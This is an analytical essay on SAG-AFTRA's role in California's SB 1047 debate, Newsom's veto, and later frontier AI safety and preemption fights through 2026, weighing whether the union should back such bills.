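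Jason George, a board member who had helped negotiate the 2023 contract, gave the explanation closest to the union's own reasoning. He told Lovely that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine" and had seen early how much AI would change. At least 11 members, including Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Ruffalo and Alyssa Milano, had posted in support before the open letter came out. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) also noted posts by Mark Hamill and by Frances Fisher, who sat on the union's negotiating committee.

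### Supporters and opponents

The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Elon Musk also supported it. SAG-AFTRA had allies in the labor movement, including the Service Employees International Union and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The AI company Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" after Wiener amended it in response to the company's complaints.

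OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. So did the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Some companies hinted that they might leave California, but this threat was weak because the bill applied to any covered developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were.

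The opponents had a better argument about who should be responsible. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), signatories from across the political spectrum objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. A developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so on this view the law should target the person who uses one to attack the power grid. Foreseeing misuse is hardest for open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill would put "undue burdens" on them and limit startups' access to advanced models.

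Supporters replied that punishing the attacker comes too late when the attack could kill thousands. The developer is also the only party that can test a model before anybody else has it. The final text was milder than some of its critics claimed. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability", but the bill required reasonable care. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so nobody would have had to shut down a model running on someone else's computer.

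This doesn't settle the open-source objection. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to consider what others might turn it into with modest further training. If others could cheaply strip the safeguards from a dangerous model, the bill might have barred its open release. Supporters could reasonably accept that restriction, since a developer can't recall a model once the public has downloaded it. But it was a real drawback, and one of Newsom's concerns.

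### The veto

Newsom first spoke about the bill at length in mid-September, at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. He said he felt a responsibility to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI, but worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He wanted California to keep its dominance in the industry. He also asked which risks were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", and added, "I can't solve for everything."

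That distinction worked against the union, because the harms it could demonstrate were deepfakes and stolen likenesses, which Newsom was addressing in other bills. He told the Los Angeles Times around the same time that a bill like this came down to "who the last person on the call was".

The anonymous person who spoke to Lovely is the source of the suspicion that Newsom had used the signing ceremony for the replica bills to soften a veto. This person said some artists felt that Newsom "has played them" and would now veto the "big one", while others still trusted him to do the right thing. This is weak evidence of a plan because it is one unnamed supporter's account of what other supporters felt. The timing is also weak evidence, since Newsom had to decide on all the bills by the end of September anyway.

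He vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state had no role. He gave three main reasons for refusing to sign:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".
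- It took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Even the "most basic functions" of a large model would face strict standards.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Newsom's first reason has some force. Because the statute fixed the threshold at $100 million, regulators could not have extended the law to a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous. The union's own examples support Newsom's point, since cheap tools can make deepfakes. But the bill aimed at much larger harms, for which the most capable models were the obvious place to start, and a gap in coverage is normally a reason to widen a bill. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the governor had in effect rejected the bill for not going far enough, and doubted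 that Newsom meant it.

The second reason fits this bill poorly, though it makes sense for AI that screens job applicants or medical scans, where the danger depends on the setting. A model that could help someone build a bioweapon is dangerous even if the company sells it as a homework helper, because the user decides what to ask it. So the developer's safeguards have to cover the whole model.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", given the scientists who had helped to write it. He also complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, blamed the tech industry's power for the veto. Gordon-Levitt and Ruffalo posted their disappointment, and *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, written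 by supporters of the bill, urged others to share such posts so that politicians would notice. The sponsors offered reporters interviews with Ruffalo and four of the union's leaders, including Astin and Joely Fisher.

On the same day, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The legislature did not override the veto. An override would have required two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 48. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the governor's experts in the following year's session.

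## Should a union back frontier AI safety bills, and has SAG-AFTRA done so since?

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier AI safety bill by Scott Wiener. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

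SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 lets the company set its own standard and requires it to be honest about whether it meets that standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls this "a very light-touch approach" in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). Late amendments to SB 53 also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

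New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to have a safety plan. The version the legislature passed in 2025 gave them 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

### The union's record since the veto

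Several labor organizations supported SB 53, but SAG-AFTRA is not on the committee's September 11, 2025 list of registered supporters. The list includes SEIU California (the state arm of the Service Employees International Union), the California Federation of Labor Unions and a council of iron workers.

The union's absence from the list is weak evidence about its view of SB 53. It doesn't show that the union opposed the bill, or even that anyone asked for its support. The union endorsed SB 1047 in a letter to the governor after the legislature had passed it, so a committee list from the same stage in 2024 would probably have missed that endorsement too. SB 53 also had less need for well-known supporters, because it followed the recommendations of Newsom's own expert group, Anthropic supported it, and the Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0.

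The union did put visible effort into state laws about its members' work. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reported that Astin and Crabtree-Ireland issued a statement of appreciation when Newsom signed SB 683, the law on fast court orders against unauthorized likenesses. In December 2025 Jason George, a board member who had also supported SB 1047, testified at a legislative hearing on AI and copyright and backed AB 412, the training-data bill. He said he expected all voice artists to be in trouble within three to five years (Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura, 2025, *Hollywood’s AI copyright frustrations boil over*). Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reported that in September 2026 Newsom signed another bill the union backed, which requires advertisers to disclose their use of synthetic performers.

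The union had much the same priorities before SB 1047. In late 2023, its magazine printed *Here are the bills the union is supporting*, a list that covered replicas, sexual deepfakes, labels on AI content, and a New York proposal to deny film tax credits to productions that used AI to displace workers.

### The dispute over preemption

The union again came closer to frontier AI safety in the fight over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes the provision and announces a letter in which 260 state legislators asked the Senate to remove it.

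A clause this broad would have threatened both kinds of law. A safety law such as SB 53 regulates AI models directly. AB 2602 and AB 1836 are less clear, because they cover computer-made replicas whether or not anyone used AI to make them. But a company that had cloned an actor's voice with an AI system could have argued that the state was regulating that system, and the actor would have had to win that argument before getting to the merits. The Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from a coalition of more than 180 groups, went to Senate leaders that May, and the Senate later removed the clause.

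Supporters of a ban then tried to attach one to the annual defense bill. SAG-AFTRA joined more than 250 organizations in a letter opposing this, according to *250+ Orgs to Congress*, an announcement by Demand Progress, the advocacy group that organized the letter. The signatories warned that without state laws, abuses could range from unfair rents to "cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or the production of biological weapons". The union had named these last two dangers in its own letter on SB 1047. Signing the new letter hardly amounts to a campaign for frontier safety, since another group organized it and the two dangers came at the end of a long sentence, after civil rights, children's privacy and fraud. But it shows that the union was still willing to support the argument publicly a year after the veto.

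Congress left the ban out of the defense bill too. On December 8, 2025, SAG-AFTRA and ten other entertainment and media unions welcomed that decision in *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025), from the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO. They objected to stopping states from enforcing "AI safety laws before Congress acts". They seem to have used "safety" to cover more than catastrophes, since their examples were laws on deepfakes, transparency and discrimination.

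The words "before Congress acts" matter more, because the unions also said they wanted federal legislation that would bring "predictability and uniformity". They were not defending state authority on principle. In 2024, according to SAG-AFTRA, Crabtree-Ireland had complained that an "inconsistent patchwork of laws" could not deal with deepfakes. AI companies also use the word "patchwork" when they ask Congress to override the states. He meant that performers in some states had too little protection, while the companies mean that they have too many rules to follow. One federal law could satisfy both if it included replica protections and overrode state laws on everything else.

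The White House proposed something like this on March 20, 2026. Its policy framework asked Congress to legislate against digital replica abuse and to preempt state AI rules. TheWrap's headline, *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework*, overstates the union's position. In the statement TheWrap quoted, the union "welcomes" the framework and uses "strongly support" only for the call for a federal replica law. The statement does not mention preemption, which the union had helped to fight less than four months earlier.

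In June, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a narrower draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That would have suspended SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The replica laws would probably have survived, because they govern contracts and finished works, though a law on training data like AB 412 might not have. A union that cared only about replicas could therefore have accepted the draft. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named labor unions among those reacting to it and reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

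By late November 2026 Congress was considering a federal "floor", a minimum standard that states could exceed. A floor would leave both safety laws and replica laws in force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, was still arguing for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

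### What the AFL-CIO resolved in June 2026

The AFL-CIO, with 65 unions and nearly 15 million workers, held its convention in Minneapolis on June 7–10, 2026. SAG-AFTRA's delegates spoke in support of resolutions on press freedom, global AI standards and the NO FAKES Act, according to the *Summer 2026* (2026) issue of its magazine. The convention also elected Astin a vice president of the federation's executive council, which gives him some influence over what other unions do about AI.

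The AFL-CIO's commitment to "global AI standards" is about work, not international rules for dangerous models. It is one sentence in Resolution 9, *We Want a Just and Peaceful World* (2026), which is mostly about trade, migration and war. The federation promised to push for global standards on the use of AI that reflect its own AI principles and ensure "the continuation of human-centric work". The text its executive council submitted doesn't mention AI catastrophes. Wittner reported that delegates adopted the resolution on June 9. The AFL-CIO's principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), are subtitled "Principles to Protect Workers" and open with AI in the workplace.

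The AFL-CIO's main AI commitments are in Resolution 7, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026). They include stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, job training, and a say for workers in AI research. The federation also backed the NO FAKES Act there as a way to prevent job losses, and vowed to stop "Big Tech billionaires" from releasing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies". Supporters of frontier AI safety bills could quote that language, but the harms the federation listed were of a different kind, such as surveillance, discrimination and prices that vary by zip code. According to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*, the federation called for "worker-centered AI safety guardrails" in Resolution 8, in a list that also covered heat illness, silica dust and asbestos.

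In its own proposal to the convention, SAG-AFTRA asked for federal tax incentives to bring film and television production back to the United States. The proposal, which had nothing to do with AI, passed unanimously.

Some unions have gone further than the federation. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. The artists who lobbied for SB 1047 had used the same phrase. In September 2026, Weingarten and the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, also endorsed a Senate bill to tax AI companies and spend the money on displaced workers, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The public employees' union AFSCME kept closer to unions'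 usual concerns. In its August 2026 resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), it complained that officials were using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and outsource services.

### The case for backing safety bills

An attack on the power grid would harm union members and shut down film sets, but it would also harm every other organization in the country, so that risk can't explain why a performers' union in particular should back AI safety bills. SAG-AFTRA can attract public attention that most organizations can't. Its members got an obscure technical bill into the entertainment press and onto the governor's desk with famous names attached. He vetoed it anyway, so attention may help less than it seems to when the opponents are among the state's richest companies.

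A second argument is that safety bills protect workers who speak up. California already barred employers from punishing employees who report a violation of the law. But a developer that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. SB 53 partly closes that gap. This is a good reason for the labor movement to like the bill, but a weak reason for SAG-AFTRA to, because the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, and an actor who records training data for an AI company would not be covered.

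Building coalitions is a better reason to back safety bills. The NO FAKES Act needs votes from senators who represent very few of SAG-AFTRA's members. Support from a federation of 15 million should help, and unions that want help with their bills have to help other unions with theirs. But nobody has shown that backing SB 1047 won SAG-AFTRA any votes for a replica bill, and it could exchange support with other unions without taking a position on frontier AI. Preemption gives it a more direct reason to cooperate with safety groups, because one federal clause could override both replica laws and AI safety laws.

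### The case for concentrating on workplace laws

Those who think the union should stick to workplace AI laws can point out that its influence is limited, and that if it asks a governor for many things, it may get only the ones it wanted least. If supporting SB 1047 had used up the union's goodwill with Newsom, he would probably have been less willing to sign its other bills. He signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 a week after the union endorsed SB 1047, SB 683 the next year, and the advertising law the year after that. This is only a rough test, because the 2024 replica bills faced little opposition by the time they reached him. AB 412 did fail, but technology companies had their own reasons to fight it.

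In 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions supported SB 53 and sponsored SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. He may have felt he had done enough on AI for one year. A simpler explanation is that SB 7 would have affected employers throughout the economy, while SB 53 affects a handful of AI developers and had the support of one of them. If so, a union that drops safety bills to concentrate on workplace laws may be giving up the bills that are easier to pass.

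The argument from direct benefit is weaker than it seems, at least for SAG-AFTRA, which sponsored AB 2602 even though that law mainly helps non-union performers.

The strongest reasons for SAG-AFTRA to concentrate on replica laws are expertise and enforcement. The union has spent years negotiating over what counts as a replica and how its use must be described, so it can tell a legislator which loophole a studio will try. It has no comparable knowledge of frontier models. A performer can also invoke a replica law herself, or take a contract claim to arbitration with the union's support, whereas only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. Crabtree-Ireland told the AFL-CIO convention that laws "are not enough" if workers lack the power to enforce their rights, according to *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026).

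Supporters of safety bills can answer that the union can back such a bill without writing it, since scientists and former AI company employees can supply the expertise. Workplace laws aren't always on firmer legal ground, either. Katzenberger and colleagues reported that Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, told the December 2025 hearing that courts would probably strike down AB 412 because federal copyright law limits what states can do. Bauer-Kahan disagreed.

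### Where the trade-off is real

Signing a letter takes almost no resources, and nothing in SAG-AFTRA's record suggests that its letter on SB 1047 kept a replica law from passing. The AFT and the California federation have also backed both safety and replica measures. But a long campaign would take staff, money and members' patience, all of which the union has needed for the NO FAKES Act. Members who signed its letter for that bill to keep control of their own faces may not join a campaign about computing thresholds.

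Some unions also face a conflict over jobs. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that state labor leaders at the AFL-CIO convention opposed a moratorium on new data centers because building them provides well-paid work. SB 53 doesn't restrict construction, so the building trades can comfortably support it. They would find it harder to support a safety bill that slowed AI development. SAG-AFTRA's members don't build data centers, but the union would have to ask the building trades for help.

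SAG-AFTRA's hardest choice is likely to come in Congress. Lawmakers could offer performers a federal law on digital replicas, which the union has wanted since 2023, in a package that also overrides state laws on frontier AI. The public would then lose SB 53 and the RAISE Act, perhaps with little in their place. SAG-AFTRA could say now that it would refuse such a deal unless the package included federal safety rules at least as strong as those state laws. Its December 2025 position, that states should keep their powers until Congress acts, leaves open how much Congress would have to do.
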